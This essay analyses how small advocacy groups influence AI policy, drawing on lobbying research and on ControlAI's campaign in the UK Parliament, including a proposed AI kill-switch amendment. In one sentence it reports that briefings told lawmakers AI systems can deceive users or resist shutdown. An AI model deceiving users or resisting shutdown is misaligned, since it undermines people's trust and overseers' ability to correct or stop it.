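# How much small advocacy groups that target influential people change AI policy

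## What counts as influence and how it is measured

Interest groups are organizations, such as trade associations, unions, companies and environmental organizations, that try to shape public policy without running for office. A small advocacy group is a non-profit interest group that has a few to a few dozen staff but neither a large membership nor a campaign fund. These differences in size and type affect how far research on interest groups applies to small advocacy groups. *More equal than others*, a study of Swiss policymaking by Weiler, Eichenberger and colleagues (2018), defines interest groups as membership organizations, which would exclude a ten-person AI non-profit that lives on grants.

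Suppose a small advocacy group wants a legislature to make AI developers report serious safety incidents to a regulator. It could approach the chair of the committee that handles technology bills, the aide who drafts the chair's amendments, the official who will run the reporting scheme, the professor the aide calls for advice, or a columnist they all read. It could also spend its money persuading voters to write to their legislators. A group of ten people cannot do all of this well, so it has to guess which contact is most likely to affect the rule. Its guesses will improve only if it can tell afterwards whether a contact changed anything.

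Everyone on that list except the voters is an elite, meaning a person who has direct power over a policy or influence with someone who does. Legislators, ministers, senior officials and key staff have direct power. The professor and the columnist are elite influencers, who have no formal say but whose views reach the people who do. Working through an elite influencer adds a step. The group has to persuade the columnist, who then has to persuade the chair, and either attempt can fail.

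Several kinds of organization compete for these people's attention on AI policy in 2026. Safety groups, such as the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and ControlAI, which began in London, want limits on the most powerful systems. Civil-society groups, many older than the current AI industry, come to AI through their work on privacy, discrimination, labour rights or child protection. Think tanks publish research and lend out experts, and tend to call this analysis even when one of their proposals ends up in a bill. AI developers and chipmakers employ lobbyists, hire outside firms and act through trade associations. Election funds back or attack politicians over their positions on AI, some with industry money and others with money from supporters of stricter rules. In the United States, most of these funds are super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on campaigns if they do not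 coordinate with candidates. Safety groups, many civil-society groups and the smaller think tanks count as small advocacy groups. Companies and election funds are their rivals and occasionally their allies.

### Access and influence

A group has access when a decision-maker agrees to contact with it, such as a meeting, a briefing or an invitation to testify. *Conceptualising the policy engagement of interest groups* (Halpin and Fraussen, 2017) adopts a definition on which a group with access has passed "a threshold controlled by relevant gatekeepers", who may be politicians, civil servants or journalists. The paper separates access from involvement, which a group can increase on its own. Anyone can answer a public consultation, so a group could file forty responses in a year without any official having chosen to hear from it. Prominence, which a new group cannot gain quickly by working harder,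 is limited to the few groups that officials treat as the natural voice of a constituency, as when ministers use "the farm lobby" and "the National Farmers Union" interchangeably.

Influence is a change in a decision that would not have happened without the group's action. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) likewise treats it as a causal relation between what an actor wants and the resulting decision. *The Question of Interest Group Influence* (Dür and De Bièvre 2008) uses "influence" only for control over outcomes, which it distinguishes from control over resources or people. By this definition, a well-funded group with many friends in parliament has no influence unless policy moves towards what it wants.

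Weiler and colleagues judge that most groups need access to have influence, but that access alone is not enough. Large employers are a partial exception, because officials may soften a rule for fear that a company will invest elsewhere, even before it contacts them. Small advocacy groups can't influence officials this way.

Any claim about influence depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the action. Animal Ask, a non-profit that researches strategy for animal-protection campaigns, treats the observed success rate as the baseline rate at which such proposals pass anyway, plus whatever lobbying adds. If a group backs ten bills that each have a 60 percent chance of passing, and its lobbying adds nothing, it will still win about six. If another group backs ten bills that each have a 2 percent chance, and raises each chance to 12 percent, it will win about one,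 probably because of its lobbying. A donor who compared only the number of wins would fund the first group, even though it had no influence.

### Where in the life of a rule a group can matter

Lerner (2020), in *Informational Lobbying*, follows the economists de Figueiredo and Richter in defining lobbying narrowly, as the transfer of information in private settings between interest groups and politicians or their staff. This is inside lobbying, whereas outside lobbying puts pressure on officials through the public, by letters, protests, media campaigns or elections.

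Either kind can matter at several points. For the incident-reporting rule, the first is setting the agenda, when somebody in office has to decide that unreported AI incidents deserve a hearing. Then someone drafts the text and decides whether "serious" covers a near miss, which companies must report, and how many days they have. After the vote, the regulator implements the rule by designing the form and issuing guidance, and it may or may not pursue late reports. Opponents can block the rule at each of these points, and a group that likes the existing law may do nothing except block changes.

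Someone who looks only at votes will miss much of this influence. Dür imagines a researcher who sees a European directive pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups were ineffective. The groups may have already got what they wanted while the European Commission was drafting the proposal, and so had no reason to lobby afterwards. Political scientists call this control of the agenda the "second face" of power, after a 1962 article by Bachrach and Baratz. A group with expertise but no election money probably has a better chance of influencing the agenda and the text than the votes, but those earlier stages leave the fewest public records.

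### Why influence is hard to see

Groups lobby more when they expect to win, according to Animal Ask's review of the research, so the campaigns that scholars can study are a skewed sample of those that groups could run. Many AI policy proposals have little or no precedent, so even a reliable success rate for past lobbying would be a weak guide to their chances.

Groups also choose whom they lobby, and lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, a pattern that researchers had noticed by the early 1960s. Lerner sets out the main explanations. Milbrath thought that opponents would not listen, so there was no point in talking to them. Austen-Smith and Wright argued in 1994 that groups visit their friends to stop the other side from winning them over. Hall and Deardorff argued in 2006 that groups provide labour and information to legislators who share their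 aims. On any of these accounts, a raw correlation between meetings and friendly votes is close to worthless as evidence of persuasion, since the agreement came before the meeting. But the explanations predict different effects. If Austen-Smith and Wright are right, lobbying may have succeeded even when a legislator's position did not change. If Hall and Deardorff are right, lobbying affects how much the legislator gets done, and a researcher who looks only at votes will miss the effect.

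Many actors also try to influence the same decision at once. Dür points out that a group that fails to move a decision its way may still have prevented something worse if other groups were pushing against it. Public opinion can instead make a group look more powerful than it is, when voters already want the rule it campaigns for.

Successful blocking is the hardest kind of influence to see, because it can leave no bill, vote or meeting on record. Dür gives the example of the EU's Common Agricultural Policy, where the Commission is likely to anticipate how farm lobbies will react to any reform, so the lobbies can shape a proposal without doing anything. It is just as easy to overestimate blocking, because most existing policy would survive anyway, and a group that defends it will often seem to have won when it made no difference. Animal Ask suspects that this partly explains why defensive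 lobbying appears strong in some studies.

### Four ways of measuring it

One method, which political scientists call preference attainment, is to compare the outcome with what each group wanted. Dür describes how Schneider and Baltz applied it to 15 Commission proposals in four countries. They established each group's ideal position, the lead ministry's initial position and the country's final position, and took the difference between two distances:

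influence = |group's ideal − initial position| − |group's ideal − final position|

If a group wants 8 on a ten-point scale and the government moves from 3 to 5, the distance between them shrinks from 5 to 3 and the group scores 2. The method works even when all the lobbying is secret, and a researcher can apply it to many decisions. But the government may have moved for reasons unrelated to the group. Stated positions can also mislead because, as Dür and De Bièvre observe, groups exaggerate their demands when they bargain. A group that asks for 10 in the hope of 6, and gets 6, appears to have lost.

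*Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) showed that a group's measured success also depends on whether the researcher accounts for the reversion point, which is the policy that applies if nobody decides anything. A weak incident-reporting rule, for example, looks like a failure compared with the group's ideal rule but a fair success compared with no rule.

A variant of preference attainment compares actors in pairs and scores which one's position was closer to the final decision. This underrates actors with extreme positions. When Verschuren and Arts applied it to the 1992 climate convention, the United States scored substantially lower on influence than the EU or Japan, and Dür thinks the scoring method may explain this. An AI group that demands a ban on the largest training runs and gets a reporting rule would be underrated in the same way, however far it had moved the outcome.

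A simpler method is to survey groups, their rivals or outside experts about who was influential. The answers can in principle cover every channel, including private ones, but they measure reputation for influence. A group may inflate its role to please its members, or play it down to avoid provoking a counter-campaign. Dür reports that in EU trade policy, non-governmental organizations complain of their own weakness and the power of business, while business lobbyists complain of the reverse. Experts may just repeat what earlier studies concluded. Animal Ask cites research in which lobbyists rated their own success higher than objective data would support, so a small group may be overstating its role when its annual report credits it with a law.

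Process tracing follows a single decision step by step, from what the group wanted and whom it met to how officials responded and what they decided. Cowles used it to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of large companies, helped to bring about the Single European Act, the treaty that relaunched European integration in the 1980s. Cowles's evidence was the group's access to key decision-makers, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. A careful researcher can weigh rival explanations this way, but the record nearly always has gaps, and a strict researcher may read a gap as proof that nothing happened. Researchers also have no agreed standard for judging influence. Dür discusses an oil companies' forum that fended off a European compensation fund for oil spills. The researcher who studied the case still judged the forum not particularly influential,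 because it had influenced only technical questions.

Dür expects process tracing to understate influence and preference attainment to overstate it, and recommends using both on the same decision. Accounts of AI campaigns mostly use process tracing, but many come from the groups that ran the campaigns, and those are more likely to overstate influence than to understate it.

Field experiments address the counterfactual problem directly by randomly assigning real legislators to receive a message or meeting, or not, and then comparing the two groups. Because assignment is random, legislators' prior agreement with the advocacy group cannot explain a difference. In 2020, Lerner knew of no controlled experiment on informational lobbying, but a handful of experiments on lobbying lawmakers now exist. Each covers one issue in one setting and usually measures a step toward policy, such as a legislator's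 stated position. Researchers cannot randomly assign a whole campaign to one of two otherwise identical parliaments, so experiments work best for evaluating a briefing or letter and poorly for evaluating three years of work to shape the agenda.

### What decades of measurement produced

Surveys of the literature by Smith in 1995, Baumgartner and Leech in 1998, Burstein and Linton in 2002 and Lowery in 2013 all described mixed evidence on whether advocacy affects policy. Many studies, in some counts a majority, found no effect or a different effect from the one that theory predicted. Burstein (2020) writes in *Why Do Lobbying, Protest, and Other Forms of Advocacy Often Fail* that researchers usually expect advocacy to affect policy but are disappointed more often than not.

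Part of the confusion comes from what scholars chose to measure. Older work relied heavily on campaign contributions and final votes in Congress, which are easy to count. *Studying Organizational Advocacy and Influence* (Hojnacki, Kimball and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 110 books and articles from 1996 to 2011 and found that the field had moved on. Over a third of the works tried to measure influence, and only three articles still used contributions alone to measure a group's effort. Findings still conflicted. Witko found that contributions affect how members of Congress vote on non-ideological issues and how much effort they put into committee work on ideological ones. Wawro used data on the same members over time to control for their existing attitudes and found no consistent effect.

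The selection of cases and results can make lobbying look weaker or stronger than it is. Scholars have concentrated on the US federal government and on highly publicized controversies, where lobbying should in theory work least. Journals prefer positive results to null ones, which makes lobbying look stronger. Burstein's *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* instead uses a random sample of policy proposals and finds that most attract little political activity of any kind. Another project corrected for some of the same bias by following 98 issues in Washington, which it chose by asking randomly selected lobbyists what they were working on.

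The most recent assessment, *How Lobbying Matters* (Garlick, Junk and Brown, 2025), is more favourable. It argues that better data and research designs that isolate causes have closed the gap between public suspicion of lobbying and academic evidence within the last decade. It identifies three ways lobbying works: exchanging money for access and influence, changing policymakers' positions with information, and mobilizing citizens or coalitions. Small advocacy groups have little use for the first, so they depend on the other two.

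Evidence that lobbying can matter does not show how much the lobbying of a group with ten staff will matter. Animal Ask searched the literature for a usable estimate of lobbying's effect, found only one study that isolated it, and advised campaigners to rely on expert judgement and panels of skilled forecasters. Baumgartner has compared lobbying to the weather, since researchers can come to understand its general patterns and still be unable to predict what will happen to a particular bill.

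## Why most attempts to change policy fail

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) has the fullest count of how often attempts to change a policy succeed. It covers 98 issues in Washington that the researchers picked up between 1999 and 2002. They followed each issue for about four years and recorded who got what they wanted. A small group can start from these numbers to estimate its odds.

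### What happened to 98 issues

The researchers drew organizations from the reports that lobbyists must file with Congress, giving the busiest ones the best chance of selection. They asked a staff lobbyist at each to name the issue they had dealt with most recently. The answers ranged from trade relations with China to how Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, pays social workers in nursing homes. The sample leaves out proposals so hopeless that no lobbyist was spending time on them, so the full range of proposals a group might make has worse odds than those in the sample.

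The team grouped the people involved in each issue into sides. A side includes everyone who wanted the same outcome, even if they never spoke to one another. The team found 214 sides. Of these, 130 wanted change and 84 defended the policy already in force, according to Baumgartner's class slides, *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (2008). About 40 percent of the 2,221 advocates on these sides were government officials.

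| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy did not change on 59 percent of the issues. The failure rate for sides that wanted change is probably higher, because on 22 issues two or more of those sides wanted different changes and worked against one another.

When policy did change, the change was usually large. One of the modest changes was a set of 22 small federal grants for newborn hearing tests, which the campaigners saw as a first step toward insurance coverage for all. In one of the large changes, the Environmental Protection Agency cut the sulfur allowed in gasoline by 90 percent, which threatened small refineries in the western states with bankruptcy. Political scientists call this pattern of long stability and occasional large jumps punctuated equilibrium.

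Most of the campaigns were long. On 62 of the 98 issues, lobbying began before the two-year Congress in which the study began and continued after that Congress ended. Farm groups had pushed for years to sell food to Cuba, and they reintroduced their bill in every Congress from 2001 without coming close to passing it. The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) in Washington concludes that patience is worthwhile, since nobody knows in advance which issue will suddenly move. The numbers partly support this. Of the 68 issues on which policy had not changed after two years, ten saw a change in the next two, about 15 percent. If that rate continued, policy would have changed on about half of the 98 issues by the sixth year. A group whose funding ran out after two years would have missed ten of the 27 significant changes. But presidents and Congresses also change over time, so the later policy changes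 are weak evidence that persistent lobbying works.

### Why money predicted so little

The team tested whether organizations won more often when they had larger campaign contributions, lobbying budgets, memberships or assets, or more lobbyists who had recently left government. Across more than 1,200 organizations, no correlation between a resource and success reached 0.10, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. The correlation between a side's combined resources and its success was 0.08. Sides that included members of *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies were no more likely to win. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52 percent of the time. According to the publisher's summary of the book, Baumgartner and colleagues attribute less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts to resources.

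Their main explanation is that existing policy already reflects past power. Take federal student loans at the time of the study. Banks lent the money, the government guaranteed repayment, and students paid more than they would have paid by borrowing from the government directly. The banks had won this arrangement in earlier rounds. A new bill would only adjust it, and the banks' wealth gives little guide to whether the next adjustment will favour them or the students. Baumgartner puts the argument as a simple equation, with E standing for chance:

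policy = power + E

change in policy = change in power + E

Over two or four years the balance of power hardly shifts, so any change in policy is mostly due to chance. Today's resources should therefore predict current policy quite well but be a poor guide to how it changes next. Over decades, newly organized interests should still be able to change policy.

This explanation of the near-zero correlations is plausible, but Baumgartner and colleagues also give at least two others. First, rich and poor organizations often end up on the same side. When AIDS activists and drug companies both wanted more federal money for AIDS drugs, they shared the lobbying costs, and each company paid ten times as much as each activist group. Everyone on a side gets the same outcome, so if sides include both rich and poor organizations, an individual organization's wealth can't predict much. Second, strong sides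 provoke strong opponents. Where organized interests were active on both sides of an issue, the resources for and against change were positively correlated, at about 0.4.

The cleanest test is the issues on which one side was far richer, but there were only 19. Challengers had a large advantage on 12 of them, and policy changed on five, or 42 percent, almost exactly the rate for all 98 issues. Defenders had a large advantage on the other seven, and policy held on six. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a lot of money is more useful for protecting a policy than for changing one.

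Results also depended on who the opponents were. Business won nine of the 11 issues on which it faced labour unions, but only nine of the 16 on which it faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations. This is somewhat encouraging for small advocacy groups, because the side that was outspent did not always lose. The equation is less encouraging, because opponents whom existing policy already favours can keep their advantage while winning only half of the new fights.

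### Officials as allies and opponents

Support inside government was the one resource that seemed to matter. The side with more high-level allies, meaning congressional party leaders and the White House, won 78 percent of the time, according to the project's most quoted figure. *Partners in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner, 2015) cites this figure from the published book and compares it with 50 percent for the side with more campaign contributions.

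In the manuscript that Baumgartner and colleagues submitted in July 2008, the side with more high-level allies won on 45 percent of 31 issues, which is no better than chance. In Baumgartner's slides that November, the figure was 78 percent of 23 issues, with ties and issues without an opposing side excluded. Excluding issues can't add wins, but the number of wins rose from 14 to 18, so the team must also have corrected how it coded some allies or outcomes. The published figure of 78 percent is the one to use, but with only 23 issues, the true rate could plausibly be from about 58 to 90 percent.

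It also gives little evidence about cause. Mahoney and Baumgartner studied the same 98 issues and argue that officials spend their time on fights they think they can win. Officials look for sides that already have plenty of resources and the support of other prominent officials, and they ignore the pleas of individual lobbyists. An official who joins likely winners will often be on the winning side without having caused the win.

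Baumgartner and colleagues also estimated each side's chance of success within two years, holding other factors at typical values. Success meant at least a modest change in policy for challengers and keeping the status quo for defenders.

| Situation | Side that wants change | Side that defends the status quo |
|---|---|---|
| Administration not active against it | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Administration active against it | 0.06 | 0.29 |
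| Far fewer resources than its opponents (20th percentile) | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Far more resources than its opponents (80th percentile) | 0.32 | 0.94 |

A badly outspent defender of the status quo still does better than a very well-funded challenger trying to change it. A defender whom the president opposes has about the same chance of success as a challenger whom the president does not oppose. In the raw counts, significant change followed within two years on only one of the 18 issues where the administration actively defended the status quo, and on seven of the 12 where it pushed for change. Opposition from members of Congress or from other organized interests had no detectable effect.

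Suppose a small advocacy group is part of a side that wants a federal rule on reporting serious AI incidents. It thinks there is an even chance that the administration will come out against the proposal. Its side's chance of success is then:

0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.15

The group finds out that one department objects to a single clause. Dropping the clause would cut the risk of active opposition from 50 to 20 percent:

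0.8 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.204

This is a gain of about five percentage points, or one extra success in every 19 such campaigns, and the group has to accept a weaker rule to get it. If the rule already exists and the same effort cuts the risk of the administration pushing for repeal from 50 to 20 percent, the rule's chance of surviving rises from 58.5 to 76.2 percent, a gain of almost 18 points. Keeping the administration neutral therefore raises a defender's chance of success by about three times as much as a challenger's.

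The real gain from changing an administration's mind is probably smaller than the gap between 0.24 and 0.06 suggests, because administrations may oppose mainly the proposals they expect to stop. The estimates are also for a whole side, which had about ten major participants on average, so a group of ten staff would deserve only part of the credit. The model for challengers fits poorly even after two years and has hardly any predictive power after four, so I would treat 0.24 only as "about one in four" and 0.06 only as "very unlikely".

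### What keeps existing policy in place

The most common problem was lack of attention. Over 40 percent of the sides reported a lack of interest or support, which hurts proposals for change and helps those defending existing policy. Having no organized opponents made little difference. Policy changed on 32 of the 80 issues (40 percent) where organized interests were active on more than one side, and on eight of the other 18 (44 percent). For example, telephone companies paid for a campaign to abolish a 3 percent federal tax on phone service and recruited dozens of consumer and citizen groups to represent it publicly. They faced no explicit opposition, but Congress did not repeal the tax during the study.

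A proposal in Congress can stall at several stages. In both houses, a legislator has to champion it, the chairs of subcommittees and committees have to take it up, and party leaders have to schedule time for a vote. Many of these people helped write the existing policy and are hard to persuade that it has failed. Lawmakers from the other party may ignore a proposal, even if they don't object to it, because they have their own priorities.

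Defenders also have the easier argument. They can win by raising doubts about cost or side effects, while challengers have to show that the existing policy is bad and that their alternative will work. Defenders nearly always unite behind the existing policy, whereas challengers may split over what should replace it. Each policy has a community of officials, professionals and advocates who know the facts and quickly point out whatever a new argument leaves out. Baumgartner and colleagues call the result an "information-induced equilibrium", which they consider perhaps the most important source of stability.

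Besides facing these obstacles, politicians are not perfectly open to change themselves. One reason is status-quo bias, the tendency to prefer an option because it is the existing one. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2018) compared how sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and ordinary citizens handled hypothetical decisions. The politicians were more likely than the citizens to stick with a policy when it was presented as the status quo, and more inclined to keep putting resources into a failing project because of what they had already spent on it. The tasks involved no party whip or angry constituents, so they can't show how much of the policy stability in Washington comes from psychology. They do suggest that a lawmaker who agrees with a group's analysis may still lean towards leaving things alone.

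### What affluent Americans want

A much larger dataset, built from opinion polls instead of lobbying reports, has the same tilt towards the status quo. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) took 1,779 questions that pollsters asked about proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened within four years. Their "economic elites" are Americans around the 90th percentile of income, most of whom have no contact with a legislator.

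According to figures quoted in Vote Earth Now's *Study*, the government adopted about 18 percent of the changes that one in five of these affluent Americans favoured, and about 45 percent of those that four in five favoured. So even with four in five in favour, about 55 percent of changes failed.

The paper became famous for a different result. Gilens and Page put the preferences of affluent citizens, average citizens and organized interest groups into one statistical model. The affluent and the interest groups each had a substantial independent effect on policy, while average citizens had almost none. Journalists took this to mean that the United States was an oligarchy.

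Critics disputed this reading. Bashir (2015) noted that the model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. He also used simulations to argue that it could miss real influence by average citizens, because their preferences are so similar to those of the affluent. Enns (2015) argued that this similarity means policy would end up in much the same place whichever group politicians followed. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the rich and the middle class differed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. On those, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent.

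Gilens and Page replied that agreement is a poor substitute for influence. If average citizens get what they want only when the affluent happen to want it too, they have what Gilens calls "democracy by coincidence", which ends when the two groups disagree. I think the critics are right that the data can't support a confident claim of oligarchy, but as Gilens and Page argue, frequent agreement doesn't show that politicians listen to average citizens.

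For a small advocacy group, the adoption rates, which the critics do not dispute, matter more than who wins this argument. Even a change that four in five affluent Americans support is more likely to fail than to pass. The rates also reflect what people wanted, not what anyone did about it, so they can't show how much a campaign would improve the odds of adoption.

### How far this applies to AI

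Few places have rules written specifically for the most powerful AI systems. Elsewhere, a group that wants such a rule is challenging the status quo. A company that prefers no rule is defending it, and benefits whenever a committee runs out of time. Based on the 98 issues, the starting estimate for the group's chance of success is about one in four over two years, and much lower if the administration opposes it.

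Some of the forces that hold old policies in place are weaker in AI, though. No committee chair has spent twenty years defending the current approach to AI incidents, and the community of experts is young and divided. The equation also depends on power staying roughly constant, but the AI industry's wealth and the number of people worried about its products have both grown quickly. If power is changing, policy should change more than usual, but the equation doesn't predict which side will gain more. Still, liability, privacy and copyright laws already apply to AI companies, and those laws were shaped by many earlier political fights.

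AI also gets more public and media attention, or salience, than most of the 98 issues. Policy changed on 21 of the 64 issues with low or moderate salience (33 percent) and on 19 of the 34 with high or very high salience (56 percent). This is weak evidence of a link, because the split was made after seeing the data and Baumgartner and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship across their four levels of salience. They also warn that attention may follow likely change instead of causing it. Three of the four most salient issues that changed were major initiatives of the president.

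The sample also covers only the US federal government around the year 2000, so it can't show how often proposals succeed in the European Union or in a state legislature. It includes few foreign policy issues and no major questions of defence strategy, and Baumgartner and colleagues say that lobbying does not drive such decisions in the same way. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to policies such as export controls on AI chips, where national security officials have much of the say.

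The study is also old, and its team has returned to it. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues ask whether the winners on the 98 issues are still the winners and whether business has gained ground on citizen groups. They presented the work at conferences in 2023 and 2024, but the published abstract contains only these questions. Baumgartner's CV (2025), dated August, still lists it as a conference paper, with no journal article.

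Blocking a policy change is easier than winning one, but this can also help people who want AI rules, because a rule becomes the status quo once it passes. Two of the 98 issues are good examples. Congress passed a law to protect hospital workers from needle injuries with no votes against it, and nobody tried to repeal it. The sulfur limits survived a change of president, and the new administration extended them to diesel.

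Other rules from the same years lasted a few months. After the 2000 election, the outgoing Clinton administration issued broad rules, long sought by unions, to protect workers from injuries in physically demanding jobs. Congress revoked them shortly after George W. Bush took office, before they had taken effect. Bush's appointees also rescinded a Clinton-era limit on mining sites that had come from one department's legal opinion. A rule seems to be protected as the status quo once people have adapted to it, which takes time after it is signed.

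Some AI rules are easier to undo than others. Donald Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and when the European Commission wanted to postpone parts of it in 2025, it needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments. Keeping the status quo can also leave states free to regulate, as when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws.

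A group with a choice should therefore prefer a statute to an executive order, and a start date well before the next election. It should also be careful about what it settles for. If the first incident-reporting law defines "serious" so narrowly that companies rarely have to report anything, the companies will defend that definition, and the group's chance of changing it will be back to one in four.

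## Who gets meetings and what follows from them

Before a group can argue about the word "serious" in an incident-reporting bill, it needs a meeting with someone who has influence over the bill. Most politicians have little time for such meetings. British parliamentarians often have only two to five staff, who handle constituents' problems as well as legislation, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026). García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians.

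Far more people are asking for meetings in Washington. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counts more than 3,500 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025. That is a quarter of all federal lobbyists, and about six and a half for every member of Congress. The count includes lobbying on self-driving vehicles and data centres, but nine in ten of the lobbyists counted named AI itself in their disclosures.

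Officials tend to meet with people who have useful information, bring constituents with them, already share their aims, or give money. A small advocacy group is best placed to offer information, since a member with three staff can't research how AI systems fail. García Martínez found that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that AI systems can deceive users or resist being shut down without any engineer programming them to. Shared aims don't always follow party lines. In García Martínez's experience, meetings varied less by party than by background, such as whether the parliamentarian knew computer science or had worked on environmental problems that countries can only solve together. A group can bring constituents if it has a mailing list. It usually has no money to give, though the experimental evidence on access is strongest for money.

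### What donors get

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, reported the first randomized field experiment on whether campaign donations help people get meetings with congressional officials. A political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who lived in their districts, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. It told a randomly chosen group of the offices that these members were donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often in those offices as in the others.

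The visitors were donors either way, so the difference must come from what the offices knew about them. They were also local in both cases, which suggests that a group can't make up for a lack of donors by sending constituents alone. But the experiment ended with the meeting, and officials may meet with donors without changing how they vote.

In a second experiment, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez (2020, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*) tested how municipalities in California, Texas, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania handled requests for public records. They found no evidence that cities treated political donors better than other engaged citizens. A request that formally invoked freedom of information law did make cities more likely to comply and to send a first reply sooner.

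These results are compatible. A city must release public records by law, so it doesn't matter much who asks, whereas a senior congressional aide can choose whom to meet. The settings also differ, and a null result can mean that an effect was too small to detect. For a group without money, the practical lesson is to use legal rights where they exist, because a records request doesn't depend on goodwill, although it yields documents rather than a meeting. Neither experiment measured whether any policy changed.

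### From cold email to signature

ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament is the best-documented attempt by a small AI advocacy group to get access without money or contacts. The group wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It plans to meet everyone with a role in the democratic process, explain the risk, and ask each to take a public position. Most of the figures come from ControlAI, and others come from an Effective Altruism Forum assessment by lgonza (2026) and a co-author, who used ControlAI's data.

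ControlAI had no insider contacts, so it began its campaign by writing to all lawmakers to ask for meetings. García Martínez writes that finding the first supporter was the hardest step because early signatories could not point to colleagues who had already signed and felt they were taking a bigger risk.

The second step was an introductory briefing. García Martínez gave 140 of them between September 2024 and February 2026, about two a week. The parliamentarian attended 126 in person, and the other 14 were with staff alone. Of the sample, 42 percent were MPs, 35 percent were peers (unelected members of the House of Lords), and 22 percent sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

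At the briefing, ControlAI asked the parliamentarian to sign a short statement. It refers to warnings about extinction from AI scientists and company heads, says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Staff and MPs who saw an early version told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The group kept the word, and by 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatures, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. About three of ControlAI's nine to 15 staff did this work.

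ControlAI reports that 48.5 percent of the parliamentarians it met who were not already supporters signed afterward. This rate is high, but it excludes everyone who ignored the email or declined to meet. Those who accepted were probably more curious or worried to begin with, so the rate doesn't show how much the meetings persuaded them.

At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so more than 40 parliamentarians probably signed by email or before their meeting began. The assessment attributes five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails by then, which is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with one for every two meetings. Colleagues may have recruited some of the other signatories. García Martínez says that after 40 or 50 signatures, existing supporters began to introduce others and meetings became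 easier to get.

García Martínez also writes that the message was "spreading faster and faster", but the published totals do not show this for signatures. ControlAI passed 100 signatures in December 2025, about 15 months after its first briefings, an average of six or seven a month. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, put the number at "more than 125" at the end of July 2026, which is roughly three or four new signatures a month since December. The group may have run out of easy recruits, or it may have shifted its effort from collecting signatures to getting existing signatories to act.

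### From signature to parliamentary action

In one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what a single lawmaker could do about the problem. García Martínez has since tried to raise specific next steps earlier in briefings. The simplest is to speak in public. In December 2025, MPs used debates and newspaper articles to call for a prohibition on superintelligence, and asked about extinction risk in committee meetings.

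Two debates in the House of Lords followed in January 2026. In the 8 January debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings, one peer urged the government to recognize the extinction threat publicly, prevent superintelligence from being developed in Britain and champion an international ban. These demands are nearly identical to ControlAI's. The same peer described a lifelong interest in the subject that began with a book by an Oxford astrophysicist. ControlAI may have given this peer an occasion to speak and some good lines, but the peer was already concerned.

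The debate of 29 January was about superintelligent AI. One speaker compared a possible agreement on AI to the Chemical Weapons Convention and cited the committee that drew up Britain's limits on embryo research before the science had reached them, according to Westminster Brief, which carries parliamentary transcripts. When peers returned to the subject on 3 February, Lord Leong made no new commitment for the government, saying it would "legislate where necessary", but carefully, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026).

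ControlAI claims that its work led to both debates. It did brief many peers, and the debates came soon after its first hundred signatures. García Martínez also acknowledges outside causes, including the spread of sexualized deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. ControlAI plausibly helped put superintelligence on the Lords' agenda, and its contribution was probably substantial, since few other organizations were asking peers to talk about extinction.

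### The kill-switch amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, tabled new clause 12 (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 18 March 2026. He drafted it with ControlAI's input, and 11 Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* notes that NC12 could have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

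The clause would have allowed regulations letting the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. According to the text in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), an order would have required that a relevant network or information system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of an order. Data centres would have had to run regular drills and install the equipment needed to carry out an order. Every six months, the government would have had to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI.

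The House of Commons debated NC12 on 16 June, along with many other amendments, and several Labour backbenchers spoke for it. The minister was sympathetic but declined it (Hansard, 2026). He said that the Bill already allowed the Secretary of State to direct regulated bodies when a compromised system threatened national security, and that this could include ordering them to stop using an AI model and isolate it. He encouraged NC12's supporters to work with the government on other ways to reduce the risk.

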